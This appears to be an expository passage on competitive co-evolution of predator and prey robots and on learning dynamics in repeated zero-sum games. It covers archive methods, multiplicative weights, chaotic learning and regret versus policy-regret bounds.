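In another experiment, the prey had no camera and the robots met twice in each of five arenas. The arenas varied in size and shape, three contained cylindrical obstacles, and one had an inner wall with a doorway. This variety was meant to preserve abilities that are useful whatever the opponent does, such as avoiding obstacles. A sudden change of strategy that destroys such an ability does more harm in a rich environment, so selection should be less likely to keep it. This might prevent losses like that of the real predator that lost the ability to avoid walls. Some replications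 improved over the whole run, but average scores rose only slightly, and only during the first 20 generations.

### Evolving against an opponent that stays the same

Evolving one species against a single strong opponent that never changes would make that species' environment stationary. This might seem better than co-evolution, which often loses what it has gained.

Nolfi and Floreano took the best predators and prey from all the experiments described so far and evolved new opponents for them from scratch. Ordinary evolution, against a fixed opponent, always reached optimal or nearly optimal results within 100 generations. It could therefore beat even the best robots that co-evolution had produced.

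They then made the task harder by removing the cameras, putting a lamp on each robot, and having both species use light sensors to judge where the other was. The arena was now 60 cm wide with 13 cylindrical obstacles. Most of the co-evolved prey learned to wait until the predator was about 10 cm away before running, which drew the predator into a pursuit it had little chance of winning.

Predators evolved against these prey as fixed opponents failed in eight of ten runs, where even the best made a catch less than 15 per cent of the time. With co-evolution, the best predators caught the best co-evolved prey at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of ten runs. Evolution with a fixed opponent failed because of disengagement, since almost every random predator scored zero against an expert prey. Co-evolving predators started against incompetent prey, and the task became harder as they improved.

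This is an advantage of co-evolution, and it shows that a stationary environment isn't enough for a learner to succeed if it almost never gets a reward. But a catch rate of 25 per cent is modest, and only the predators benefited. Prey evolved against a fixed opponent were still very effective against the co-evolved predators. The all-or-nothing score also made the task especially hard for beginners. Partial credit for getting close might have helped, although Nolfi and Floreano warn that such rewards can impose the experimenter's mistaken assumptions about what a good robot should do.

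### Whether it is better to be easy to change

Nolfi and Floreano argue from these results that if no strategy works against everything the opponents can do, a cycle is the best available outcome rather than a failure. A lineage should then favour simple strategies that a few mutations can turn into other simple strategies. Floreano and colleagues use the phrase "the optimum is always now" to express the same view.

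There is good evidence that each single strategy had a simple counter-strategy. Evolution from scratch nearly always found one. Floreano and colleagues also ran a much larger search among prey. They built 4,194,304 prey, one for each combination of positive and negative signs in the prey's 22 parameters, and tested each against nine predators from one run, in almost 40 million contests. They divided the prey into 100 groups with similar genotypes. For every predator, each group contained several prey with a perfect score, so a lineage of prey had good counter-strategies close to its own genotype, whatever that genotype was. Some of these prey may have been lucky, because the contests always started from the same position.

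A general strategy could still have been worth having. Prey can exploit a fox that always searches the same burrow, but not one that chooses between two burrows at random with equal odds. The hall-of-fame experiment is more direct evidence. It used the same robots and arena as the runs that cycled, but it produced robots that were somewhat more general, both in direct contests and in the master tournament. So more general strategies existed, and evolution could reach them when the test opponents were varied enough. The cycling came at least partly from selecting only against recent opponents.

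Nolfi and Floreano also predict that the cycles should become shorter over time if they are right that selection favours lineages that change easily. In the best replication, the prey returned to B2 after 37 generations and then after 40, which is no sign of shortening, but two intervals from one run cannot settle the question. A better test would be to mutate early and late champions many times and count how often the mutants play the other strategy well.

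Two decades later, Simione and Nolfi reported long-term global progress in simulated predators and prey of a different design, using an algorithm that discards changes that help only against current opponents. Pursuit and evasion alone therefore do not rule out lasting improvement, and the 1998 claim needs a condition. If selection rewards only success against recent opponents, and those opponents soon change, a strategy that is easy to replace can serve a lineage better than a general one that does slightly worse against current opponents.

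### Robots that change during their lives

A lineage needs generations to replace one strategy with another. A robot that can adjust during a contest might do so in seconds, and Nolfi and Floreano expected cycling to favour this ability. Floreano and Nolfi, in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species* (1997), had already compared three kinds of controller, with the same network and the same five bits for each connection:

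- In fixed controllers, the bits set the sign and strength of the connection, which never changed during the robot's life.
- In noisy controllers, two of the bits set a level of random noise, and the robot added a fresh random amount to the connection's strength at every step.
- In learning controllers, the bits set the sign, one of four learning rules and a learning rate. The strength started at a random value and then changed with activity. The rules were Hebbian, which means that the change in a connection depends on the activity of the two units it joins.

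They evolved predators and prey together six times with each kind. The score was now the time until contact, which the predator had to shorten and the prey had to prolong. To compare the species, they counted the generations in which the predators scored higher and subtracted the number in which the prey did. The result can range from −100 to 100.

With fixed controllers, the average was 16.67, and the runs varied so much that neither species had a clear advantage. With learning controllers, the average was 72, which means the predators were ahead in about 86 of 100 generations. The difference was statistically significant.

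Predators with fixed controllers usually tracked prey well in only one direction, because turning equally well both ways required precise values for all the connections from the camera. A learning predator needed only the correct sign for each connection. When the prey appeared on one side, the connections from that side of the camera were active and grew stronger, and the predator turned faster that way. In one contest the prey kept driving in a circle. The predator turned on the spot three times while its connections strengthened, and on the fourth turn it drove straight at the prey.

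The prey had learning controllers too, so the predators might have won only because learning made the prey worse. To check, Floreano and Nolfi tested learning predators against prey that had evolved with fixed controllers. In a master tournament the learning predators scored 42 on the same index, whereas predators with fixed controllers had scored −12 against those prey. The comparison used one run of each kind, but it suggests that learning made the predators better.

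The prey's gain from noise is much less certain. In five of the six runs with noisy controllers, the prey evolved higher noise levels than the predators, and their paths became erratic and hard to follow, as one would expect from Miller and Cliff's argument about protean behaviour. However, the index was 11.66, statistically indistinguishable from the result with fixed controllers, so the prey did not measurably win more often. All the robots began with random noise levels, so the final difference could have arisen because selection removed noise from the predators, which needed to aim, without favouring it in the prey. Noise did clearly make the swings in the scores smaller. A prey that keeps changing its path presents the predator with many kinds of behaviour within a single life, so a predator that specializes in one of them gains less.

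Floreano and colleagues later added one more bit to each connection, which determined whether the connection would be noisy or would learn. Predators consistently evolved learning connections. Prey alternated between noisy and learning connections, but this made no difference because the predators won almost every time. The predators' master tournament scores also rose slightly over the generations, while the prey's did not. Learning helped the predator because its camera could detect the prey from across the arena, which gave it time to adjust. The prey's sensors could not detect the predator until it was about a centimetre away.

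## Four methods for keeping progress from being lost

The Khepera predators and prey kept abandoning strategies and rediscovering them, and an archive of past champions only partly solved the problem. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) used far longer runs and compared four methods for preventing such losses. Co-evolution can stall for more than one reason. These reasons are hard to separate in a robot chase but easier to see one at a time in simple number games.

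### Losing contact and going in circles

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) defines three "number games" in which each player's true quality is visible. In the simplest, each player is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Only wins and losses affect which players reproduce, so a researcher can compare success in the contests with true quality. Noble's lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* summarises the games and describes results for two populations of 25 players. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 opponents, but when each met only one, the populations periodically disengaged, leaving both with nothing to improve against.

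This happens, for example, when every player in one population is between 60 and 65 and every player in the other is between 40 and 45. A player at 65 then leaves no more offspring than one at 60, so random mutation drives change instead of selection.

*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) used players made of 100 bits, all zero at the start, and counted the ones. When a mutation was equally likely to set a bit to 1 or 0, both populations reached 100, although mutation alone would have taken them only to about 50. When mutations produced a 1 with probability 0.75 on one side and 0.25 on the other, both populations improved at first, but then they lost contact and selection stopped. Mutation alone moves the favoured side towards 75 and the other towards 25, so it is very unlikely to bring them together again.

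Intransitivity can stall progress even when the two sides are well matched. In another of the games, each player has several numbers, and two players compare only the number on which they are closest. Suppose A is (1, 6), B is (4, 5) and C is (2, 4). A beats B, because they are closest on the second number and 6 beats 5. B beats C on the second number too. But C beats A, because they are closest on the first number and 2 beats 1.

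If one population plays B, the other does well to switch to A. The first then does well to switch to C, and the other to B. The totals for B, A, C and B are 9, 7, 6 and 9, so every switch wins, but two of the three lower the total. A player that is higher on both numbers always wins, so selection could lead to real improvement, but it need not. Noble reports that in a version with ten numbers, true quality fell, and that random drift was not the cause.

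The two problems need different cures. For loss of contact, Cartlidge and Bullock proposed reducing the reward for being unbeatable. As Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge explain, a player on the stronger side that wins a share x of its contests gets the fitness

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

With v = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. With v = 0.5, a player that wins half its contests gets the highest fitness, 1, and a player that wins all of them gets 0. The lower setting gives the weaker side opponents it can sometimes beat, but it does not stop the cycle of A, B and C. To break that cycle, a method has to test players against more than their current opponents.

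Real contests may resemble these games more than one would expect. Bucci and Pollack show in *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution* that, for a large class of co-evolution problems, one can place the players in an n-dimensional space and treat each contest as a comparison of numbers.

### A chase of 75 billion steps

Nolfi and Pagliuca simulated the MarXbot, a round robot 17 cm across, in a 3 m by 3 m arena. Predator and prey both had an all-round camera, so the prey could see the predator coming. Each robot had a recurrent network with 25 internal LSTM units, which can hold information over many time steps. The prey's wheels could turn at 10 radians per second and the predator's at 8.5. The researchers chose these speeds so that neither species would reach the highest or lowest possible score, which guards against loss of contact.

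An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. If the predator touched the prey at step C, the scores were

$$F_{\text{predator}} = \frac{1000 - C}{1000}, \qquad F_{\text{prey}} = 1 - F_{\text{predator}}$$

The contest was therefore constant-sum, like the Khepera contests, but a quick catch earned the predator more than a late one.

All four methods changed the networks with the same evolution strategy, OpenAI-ES. It starts from one parent with connection strengths θ and makes 40 offspring θ + σε_i, where each ε_i is a list of random numbers and σ is 0.02. Each offspring plays ten episodes against ten different opponents, and F_i is its average score. In its simplest form, the estimate of the direction in which the score rises fastest is

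$$\hat g = \frac{1}{40\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{40} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The parent then takes a small step in roughly this direction. The step also depends on a running average of earlier estimates, so recent opponents still influence it somewhat after they are gone.

Each method had ten runs of 75 billion steps. A generation of 40 offspring takes at most 400,000 steps per species. A method with one parent per species could therefore run for more than 90,000 generations, while a method with ten parents split the same budget among them.

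### Four ways to choose opponents

Archive is a version of Rosin and Belew's hall of fame. In the original, published in 1997, individuals face current opponents as well as stored champions. Nolfi and Pagliuca start each store with ten random genotypes, add the fittest offspring of every generation, and draw all ten opponents from the store with equal probability. This is meant to prevent forgetting, because a predator that can no longer catch an old kind of prey will sooner or later meet it again. But however long the run, about half the opponents come from its first half, when the robots were worse.

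Maxsolve* is meant to avoid wasting time on such weak opponents. It adapts an algorithm by De Jong and works like Archive until the store holds 25,000 robots. After that, it deletes one robot per generation, chosen at random from those that are "dominated". To find them, it divides the run into ten phases and compares how well the stored robots did against the opponents of each phase. Suppose that, over three phases, predator P scored 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and predator Q scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Q dominates P because it did at least as well in every phase and better in two, so P can be deleted. A predator that scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 stays, because it is the best of the three against early prey. This matters in an intransitive contest, where a robot with a poor average may still be the only one that exposes a particular weakness.

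A store can also contain thousands of robots that play alike, since each champion descends from the one before. Archive* addresses this by evolving ten separate populations of each species, each with its own parent. All ten add their champions to a shared store and draw their opponents from it. The populations start from different random networks and may find different strategies, so the store should be more varied. However, each population gets only about a tenth as many generations.

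Generalist has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey and handles the predators as follows, with the roles reversed for the prey:

1. Test all 80 predators against all 80 prey.
2. Copy ten predators at random, and choose ten prey as training opponents.
3. Train the copies against these ten prey for 20 generations.
4. Test the trained copies against all 80 prey, including the 70 that they did not train against.
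5. Replace the worst of the 80 predators with the copies that outperform them, and start again.

In the paper's text, training opponents are chosen at random, but in its pseudocode they are the ten that do best against the selected robots.

The last two steps are meant to remove changes that help only against the training opponents. In the earlier example, the compromise prey escapes both chasing and waiting predators with probability 0.7, while the specialist escapes chasers with probability 0.9 and waiters with probability 0.3. Training against ten chasers favours the specialist. But if the full population contains 40 chasers and 40 waiters, the specialist averages only 0.6 and cannot replace the compromise. If all 80 predators are chasers, however, the specialist does replace it. With one episode per pairing, the extra testing takes less than a tenth as many episodes as the training.

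### What the four methods achieved

Nolfi and Pagliuca saved robots at the start of each run and after each tenth of it, then held a master tournament among them. With all four methods, the robots mostly did better against opponents from earlier in the run than against later ones, which is historical progress. Later robots also mostly did better than earlier robots against opponents from still later in the run, which neither had met. This is some evidence of global progress.

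The methods differed in how steady the progress was. If progress is steady, the final robots should do better the older their opponents are. The second column of the table shows for how many tenths of the run this pattern held consistently. The other columns give the results of a separate tournament, in which the best predator from each of the 40 runs met the best prey from every run.

| Method | Tenths of the run over which older opponents were steadily easier | Average score of best predators | Average score of best prey |
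|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 4 | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 4 | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 3 (predators), 5 (prey) | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 10 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Nolfi and Pagliuca claim in their abstract that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term, but also that only Generalist can produce global progress during evolution. These claims seem to conflict. The results support the first because gains outweighed losses over a whole run with every method. They support the second only if it means that Generalist alone improved in every phase, without setbacks. The other three methods also produced robots that did better against opponents they had never met, but performance sometimes fell during the run. Nolfi and Pagliuca say that these losses were less frequent than the gains, but they don't give the share of each. Their grids show averages over ten runs, so a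 single Generalist run may have had setbacks that the average hides.

The tournament among the 40 runs is better evidence of global progress, because nearly all the opponents came from other runs. The Generalist predators' score of 0.572 means they needed 428 steps on average, or about 43 seconds, counting a failure as the full 100 seconds. The Archive predators needed about 72 seconds. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of around 0.4, but Generalist was significantly better than each of the other methods for both species.

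A further comparison supports this. Generalist predators scored 0.12 to 0.14 higher against prey from the other methods than against Generalist prey, and Generalist prey scored 0.23 to 0.27 higher against predators from the other methods than against Generalist predators. Generalist robots were therefore the hardest opponents on both sides.

Differences between the archive methods are less clear. Archive* performed significantly better than Archive, even though each of its populations had far fewer generations, so variety among the opponents seems to have outweighed the loss of generations. Pruning the archive made no significant difference. The paper concludes that Archive* also outperformed Maxsolve*, but in the direct comparison the difference was not significant for either species at the paper's own threshold of 0.0167 (p = 0.112 and 0.044).

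### Where Generalist came from

Simione and Nolfi described Generalist in a 2019 preprint and a 2021 journal article. The 2025 paper credits them in its main text, although its abstract presents the method as new. Simione and Nolfi called a change opportunistic if it makes an agent do better against current competitors but worse against others. Their remedy resembles how machine-learning researchers guard against overfitting, by training a model on one set of data and checking it on another.

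The original version chose its training opponents more carefully. It sorted the 80 opponents into ten groups by which agents did well against them, and took the best opponent from each group. Ten agents then evolved against these ten opponents for 100 generations. Then all 80 old agents and the ten evolved ones competed for 80 places. A good score against a strong opponent counted for more than the same score against a weak one.

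Simione and Nolfi ran this method five times, for 150,000 generations each. The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own time and about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000. When tested against opponents from the last generation, predators improved significantly until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. A simplified version, without the grouping or the weighting, progressed for about as long but produced weaker robots.

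They also ran a plain version as a control, and it produced neither historical nor global progress. They attribute the difference to the filter against opportunistic changes. But in the plain version, every agent faced all 80 current opponents, so an agent could not succeed by beating only ten of them. The population also changes more slowly in the full method, where at most ten newcomers enter at a time and an old agent keeps its place as long as it ranks among the best 80. Some of the benefit may come from this slow turnover, which can keep old strategies in the population much as an archive does. A control that replaced agents just as slowly, but tested them only against the training opponents, would show how much the filter contributes.

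### From past opponents to possible ones

Suppose that h₁ to h_t are the opponents in an archive, and that F(π, h) is the score of policy π against opponent h. Historical and global progress then mean raising two different averages:

$$H(\pi)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}F(\pi,h_i) \qquad\qquad G(\pi)=\sum_{h}p(h)\,F(\pi,h)$$

The second sum runs over all possible opponents, each weighted by how much it matters, p(h). Ten random opponents from the archive give an unbiased estimate of H, so selection tends to raise H. Opponents outside the archive have no effect on the score. A change that raises H may also raise G if it gives the robot a skill that works against many kinds of opponent, or lower G if it exploits a habit that all the archived robots share. Nolfi and Pagliuca therefore write that global progress is not guaranteed but can be expected as a form of generalisation.

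Testing agents against a small sample of past opponents tends to produce historical progress but doesn't guarantee it. Simione and Nolfi's claim that a hall of fame guarantees such progress applies to a method that tests agents against every stored opponent. Archive draws only ten opponents from a store that grows to tens of thousands, so a robot can lose an old skill and go many generations without meeting the opponents that would reveal the loss. This may be one reason the final Archive robots found older opponents steadily easier over only 40% of the run.

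One could aim at G directly by testing agents against newly generated random opponents. These opponents would always be new, but most would be incompetent, and they would not improve as the agents did. Simione and Nolfi cite work on the board game Othello in which this approach produced much weaker players than a variant of Maxsolve did. Part of the difficulty is choosing the weights p(h). If all possible networks count equally, G mostly measures success against robots that can barely drive. Counting only strong opponents would require finding them first, which is what co-evolution was meant to do.

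No tournament can establish G either. Two of the ten Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 best prey from the other three methods. Even if those 30 were a random sample of all the prey that matter, a predator that would score below 0.5 against 15 per cent of all such prey would still do this well about one time in twenty. But the 30 prey all came from the same simulator and the same evolution strategy, and Nolfi and Pagliuca chose the two predators after seeing the results, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests. The Generalist filter has a similar limitation, because once the 70 held-out opponents help decide which robots survive, success against them no longer tests performance on unseen opponents.

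An opponent that has adapted to a particular robot also differs from one chosen at random. Another Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but one Generalist prey moved back and forth in a way that made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot.

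## Two learners in one repeated game

The robot experiments measured what co-evolving populations did, but they could not guarantee a result in advance. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for much simpler learners. Suppose the fox and the rabbit play the burrow game every night, and each adjusts its probabilities by a rule called multiplicative weights. The rule guarantees each animal low regret whatever the other does, but when both use it, their probabilities move away from the equilibrium.

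### Multiplicative weights in the burrow game

A player using multiplicative weights keeps a probability x_j for each action j. After each round it multiplies the probability by a factor that depends on what the action earned, or would have earned, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$x_j(t+1)=\frac{x_j(t)\,e^{\eta u_j(t)}}{\sum_k x_k(t)\,e^{\eta u_k(t)}}$$

Here u_j(t) is the payoff of action j in round t, and the step size η sets how strongly one round affects the probabilities.

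Let p be the probability that the fox searches left and q the probability that the rabbit hides on the left. To keep chance out of the calculation, suppose each animal learns the other's probability after every round and uses expected payoffs. The fox's payoffs are then q for left and 1 − q for right, and the rabbit's are 1 − p for left and p for right.

The game starts with p = 0.5, q = 0.6 and a large step size of 1. The fox multiplies its probability for left by e^0.6 ≈ 1.82 and its probability for right by e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, so p rises to 0.55. The rabbit earns 0.5 in either burrow, so q stays at 0.6. In the second round, the rabbit earns 0.45 from left and 0.55 from right, so q falls to 0.58. The table shows how this continues.

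| Round | Fox searches left (p) | Rabbit hides left (q) | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

The fox follows the rabbit to the left, the rabbit leaves, the fox follows it to the right, and the rabbit comes back. By round 15 the fox is back near 0.5, but the rabbit, which started at 0.6, is at 0.84.

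The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For this game it is

$$D=-\tfrac12\ln\big[4p(1-p)\big]-\tfrac12\ln\big[4q(1-q)\big]$$

D is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit as either probability approaches 0 or 1. It rises in every round, whatever the step size. On a plot of ln(p/(1−p)) against ln(q/(1−q)), the points with the same D form a closed curve around the equilibrium, and each update moves the animals along the tangent to their curve. The curve bends inwards, so a step along the tangent ends outside it, where D is higher.

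Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. Near the equilibrium, with a step size of 0.1, the animals take about 126 rounds to complete one turn and finish about 17 per cent further out than they started. They stay on their curve only in the limit of infinitely small steps, which researchers call the replicator dynamics.

In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that this happens in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability. Two players who use multiplicative weights move away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has a probability close to zero. The result also covers players with different or decreasing step sizes, and a wider family of rules that includes a form of gradient descent.

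The players do not settle at the boundary either. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung considered two-player games with a single equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. If the step size is small enough, at least two of the action probabilities keep falling arbitrarily close to zero and then recovering above some fixed level, forever.

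### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Two numbers describe the state of the burrow game, so its state moves in a plane. In continuous time, a path in a plane can't cross itself, so little more than fixed points and cycles is possible. Rock-paper-scissors needs two numbers for each player, so its state moves in four dimensions, where many more kinds of behavior are possible.

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) simulated two players of rock-paper-scissors who learn by the replicator dynamics. A win scored 1 and a loss −1. A tie gave ε to one player and −ε to the other, which kept the game zero-sum. The paper's example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, where viewers prefer one company's programme when both show the same kind.

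When ties scored zero, the learners followed regular orbits and never approached the equilibrium. With ε = 0.25, some orbits became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grew exponentially. In one chaotic orbit, where the first player started with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49 for the three moves, a small difference grew by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 units of time. Of the five starting points for which Sato and colleagues report growth rates, three gave chaos at ε = 0.25 and four at ε = 0.5. The fifth, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, stayed regular at both values. Regular and chaotic orbits lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

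Under chaotic play, payoffs varied more from round to round, but each player's average payoff was still exactly the equilibrium payoff.

Sato and colleagues also argue that chaos may be the expected outcome between capable learners. If an opponent's learning follows a regular path, even a crude forecast of its next move improves one's score, so a capable learner would exploit the regularity. Chaos prevents this by making forecasting too hard. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either converge to equilibrium or become chaotic. The simulations do not test this conjecture, because neither simulated player made forecasts.

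The outcome also depends on the exact form of the learning rule. The players in *Chaos in learning* had perfect memory. *Coupled Replicator Equations*, a follow-up, reports that learners whose memory decays can end up in repeating cycles as well as chaos.

### A bound that holds whatever the opponent does

Despite all this, each learner has a firm guarantee. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player has n actions and starts with equal probabilities, and the game lasts T rounds. The player's expected regret then satisfies

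$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The proof tracks W, the sum of the actions' weights. Each action j starts with weight 1, which is multiplied by e^{ηu_j(t)} after each round t, so the player's probabilities are always proportional to the weights. Let G* be the total payoff of the best single action and G the player's expected total payoff.

1. At the start, W = n.
2. At the end, W is at least e^{ηG*}, because the best action's weight alone is that large.
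3. In each round, W grows by the factor Σ x_j e^{ηu_j}. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that this is at most e^{ηg + η²/8}, where g is the player's expected payoff in that round.
4. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives e^{ηG*} ≤ n·e^{ηG + η²T/8}. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound.

A step size of √(8 ln n / T) minimizes the regret bound, which becomes √(T ln n / 2). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.024 and regret is at most about 59, or 0.006 per round.

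The proof holds however the opponent chooses its moves, whether it plays randomly, learns, or knows the player's rule exactly, provided it cannot foresee the player's random choice in the current round. The fox leaves one of the two burrows unsearched each night, so over 10,000 nights the better burrow is safe on at least 5,000. A rabbit using multiplicative weights therefore escapes at least 4,941 times on average, and even a fox that simulates the rabbit's learning perfectly catches it at most 5,059 times on average.

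The player must know T to choose the step size that gives this bound. If it doesn't know T, it can start with a guess and restart with a smaller step size whenever the game runs longer than the guess. With a fixed step size η, the bound on regret per round never falls below η/8, however long the game.

### Average play and current play

If both players of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play must be close to equilibrium. In the burrow game, let A be the fox's average payoff, so the rabbit's is 1 − A, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of p and q over all rounds. Suppose each animal's regret is at most ε per round. Then:

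- The fox's best single burrow would have earned it max(q̄, 1 − q̄) per round, so this is at most A + ε.
- The rabbit's best single burrow would have earned it max(p̄, 1 − p̄) per round, so this is at most 1 − A + ε.

Adding the two inequalities eliminates A:

$$\big|\bar p-\tfrac12\big|+\big|\bar q-\tfrac12\big|\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.006, both averages lie within about 0.012 of one half. The same argument works in every two-player zero-sum game. If the players used their average strategies, neither could gain more than 2ε by changing alone.

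The average can be near equilibrium while current play isn't, because the animals spend about as much time on one side of the equilibrium as on the other. Over the first 14 rounds of the table above, p ranged from 0.22 to 0.65 and q from 0.30 to 0.79, but their averages were 0.45 and 0.50. With the smaller step size that gives the bound of 59, two animals that start at 0.5 and 0.6 circle the equilibrium about eighteen times in 10,000 rounds. Their swings roughly double over that time, from a range of 0.4 to 0.6 to a range of about 0.3 to 0.7.

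Players can therefore have low regret while their strategies move away from equilibrium. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved that when players use gradient descent with a fixed step size in two-by-two zero-sum games, their regret per round goes to zero even though their strategies move away from the equilibrium.

A designer who takes the fox's policy from the last round may get one that a rabbit can easily exploit. In round 12 of the table, for example, a rabbit that knew the fox's probabilities could hide on the left and escape 78 per cent of the time. To get a policy close to the equilibrium, the designer has to average the fox's policies from all the rounds.

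A small change to the rule makes the current play converge as well. In optimistic multiplicative weights, the player replaces the latest payoff u_j(t) in the update with a simple forecast of the next one:

$$u_j(t)+\big[u_j(t)-u_j(t-1)\big]$$

The forecast assumes that the payoff will change again by as much as it has just changed. When the rabbit begins to leave the left burrow, the fox slows its move to the left before the rabbit has gone, so it overshoots less. If the animals start at 0.5 and 0.6 with a step size of 1, as in the table, but use the optimistic rule from the second update on, both are within 0.01 of 0.5 by round 15.

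Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the players' current strategies converge under optimistic multiplicative weights in a class of problems that includes zero-sum games. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves the same for another variant if the equilibrium is unique and the step size is small enough. Both results assume that every player follows the same rule, so neither guarantees convergence when only one does.

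Outside zero-sum games, even the result about averages fails, because adding the two inequalities no longer cancels the players' payoffs. Low regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player could gain by committing to one fixed action in advance. The players' actions may be correlated, and the distribution need not be close to any Nash equilibrium.

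### What regret leaves out

Regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so if the opponent responds to what the player does, regret compares the player's result with an outcome that could never have happened.

Suppose the rabbit believes that a fox never searches the same burrow two nights in a row, so it always hides where the fox searched the night before. A fox that picks either burrow with equal probability catches it on about 500 of 1,000 nights. Searching only one burrow would also have caught the rabbit about 500 times if its recorded moves had stayed the same, so the fox's expected regret is zero. But a fox that searched left every night would have caught the rabbit on at least 999 nights, because the rabbit would have hidden there every night after the first.

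Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that counts this loss. Let r_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on all the player's actions so far, and let X_1, …, X_T be the actions the player took. Stated for payoffs instead of their losses, the two measures are

$$\text{regret}=\max_y\;\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)-r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\big]$$

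$$\text{policy regret}=\max_y\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(y,\dots,y)-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$$

Regret uses the payoff action y would have earned in each round while the opponent still reacted to the player's real history. Policy regret uses the payoff y would have earned if the player had played it in every round and the opponent had reacted to that. The random fox has a regret of zero and a policy regret of about 500. The two measures agree if the opponent's moves don't depend on the player's past actions.

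Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce its regret by finding and repeating an action that leads the opponent to make every action bad. The learner does terribly, but its regret stays low because every alternative it is compared with does terribly too.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses an opponent that remembers only the player's first action. If there are two actions, the player must start with at least one of them with probability 0.5 or more. The opponent identifies that action in advance. If the player starts with it, the opponent makes every later round as bad as possible, whatever the player does. Otherwise it makes every round as good as possible. The player therefore expects to lose at least half of what the other action would have earned, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret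 is zero, because both actions give the same reward from the second round on.

That opponent never forgives. If the opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's last m actions, the player can recover from its mistakes, and Arora and colleagues show how to turn a regret bound into a policy regret bound. The player divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and updates its probabilities once per block using the block's average payoff. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers nothing but the current action, so it behaves as it would towards a player who had always used it. If ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then policy regret is at most

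$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

Longer blocks increase the first term, because the player has fewer chances to learn, and reduce the second, because a smaller share of each block is spent waiting for the opponent to forget. Arora and colleagues apply this to EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for players who see only the payoff of the action they chose. With the best block length, policy regret grows as T^(2/3).

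The guarantee is much weaker in practice than the one for ordinary regret. With two actions, an opponent that remembers one round, and 10,000 rounds, the main term of the bound is about 1,980, or 0.2 per round. With a million rounds, it falls to about 0.04 per round. The bound may be loose, since Arora and colleagues had no matching lower bound.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not cover two learners who both use multiplicative weights. The rabbit's probabilities depend on the sum of all its past payoffs, and therefore on everything the fox has done, so its memory has no limit m. The theorem would cover a rabbit that learned only from the last 50 nights.

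*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further than Arora and colleagues, claiming that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. This seems too strong, because the argument about average play in zero-sum games uses ordinary regret and holds when both players adapt. It works because ordinary regret and Nash equilibrium are both defined by what one player could gain by changing its play while the others' play stays fixed. Regret is therefore a good measure of how close play has come to equilibrium, though a poor measure of how much a player could have gained by influencing its opponent.

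### Why no simple rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Optimistic updates make play converge in zero-sum games. Two impossibility theorems limit the prospects for a rule that does the same in all games, though each depends on particular assumptions.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied "uncoupled" learning rules, in which a player's response can depend on its own payoffs and the others' actions, but not on the others' payoffs. Multiplicative weights is uncoupled, as are most learning rules. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, even among games with only one equilibrium.

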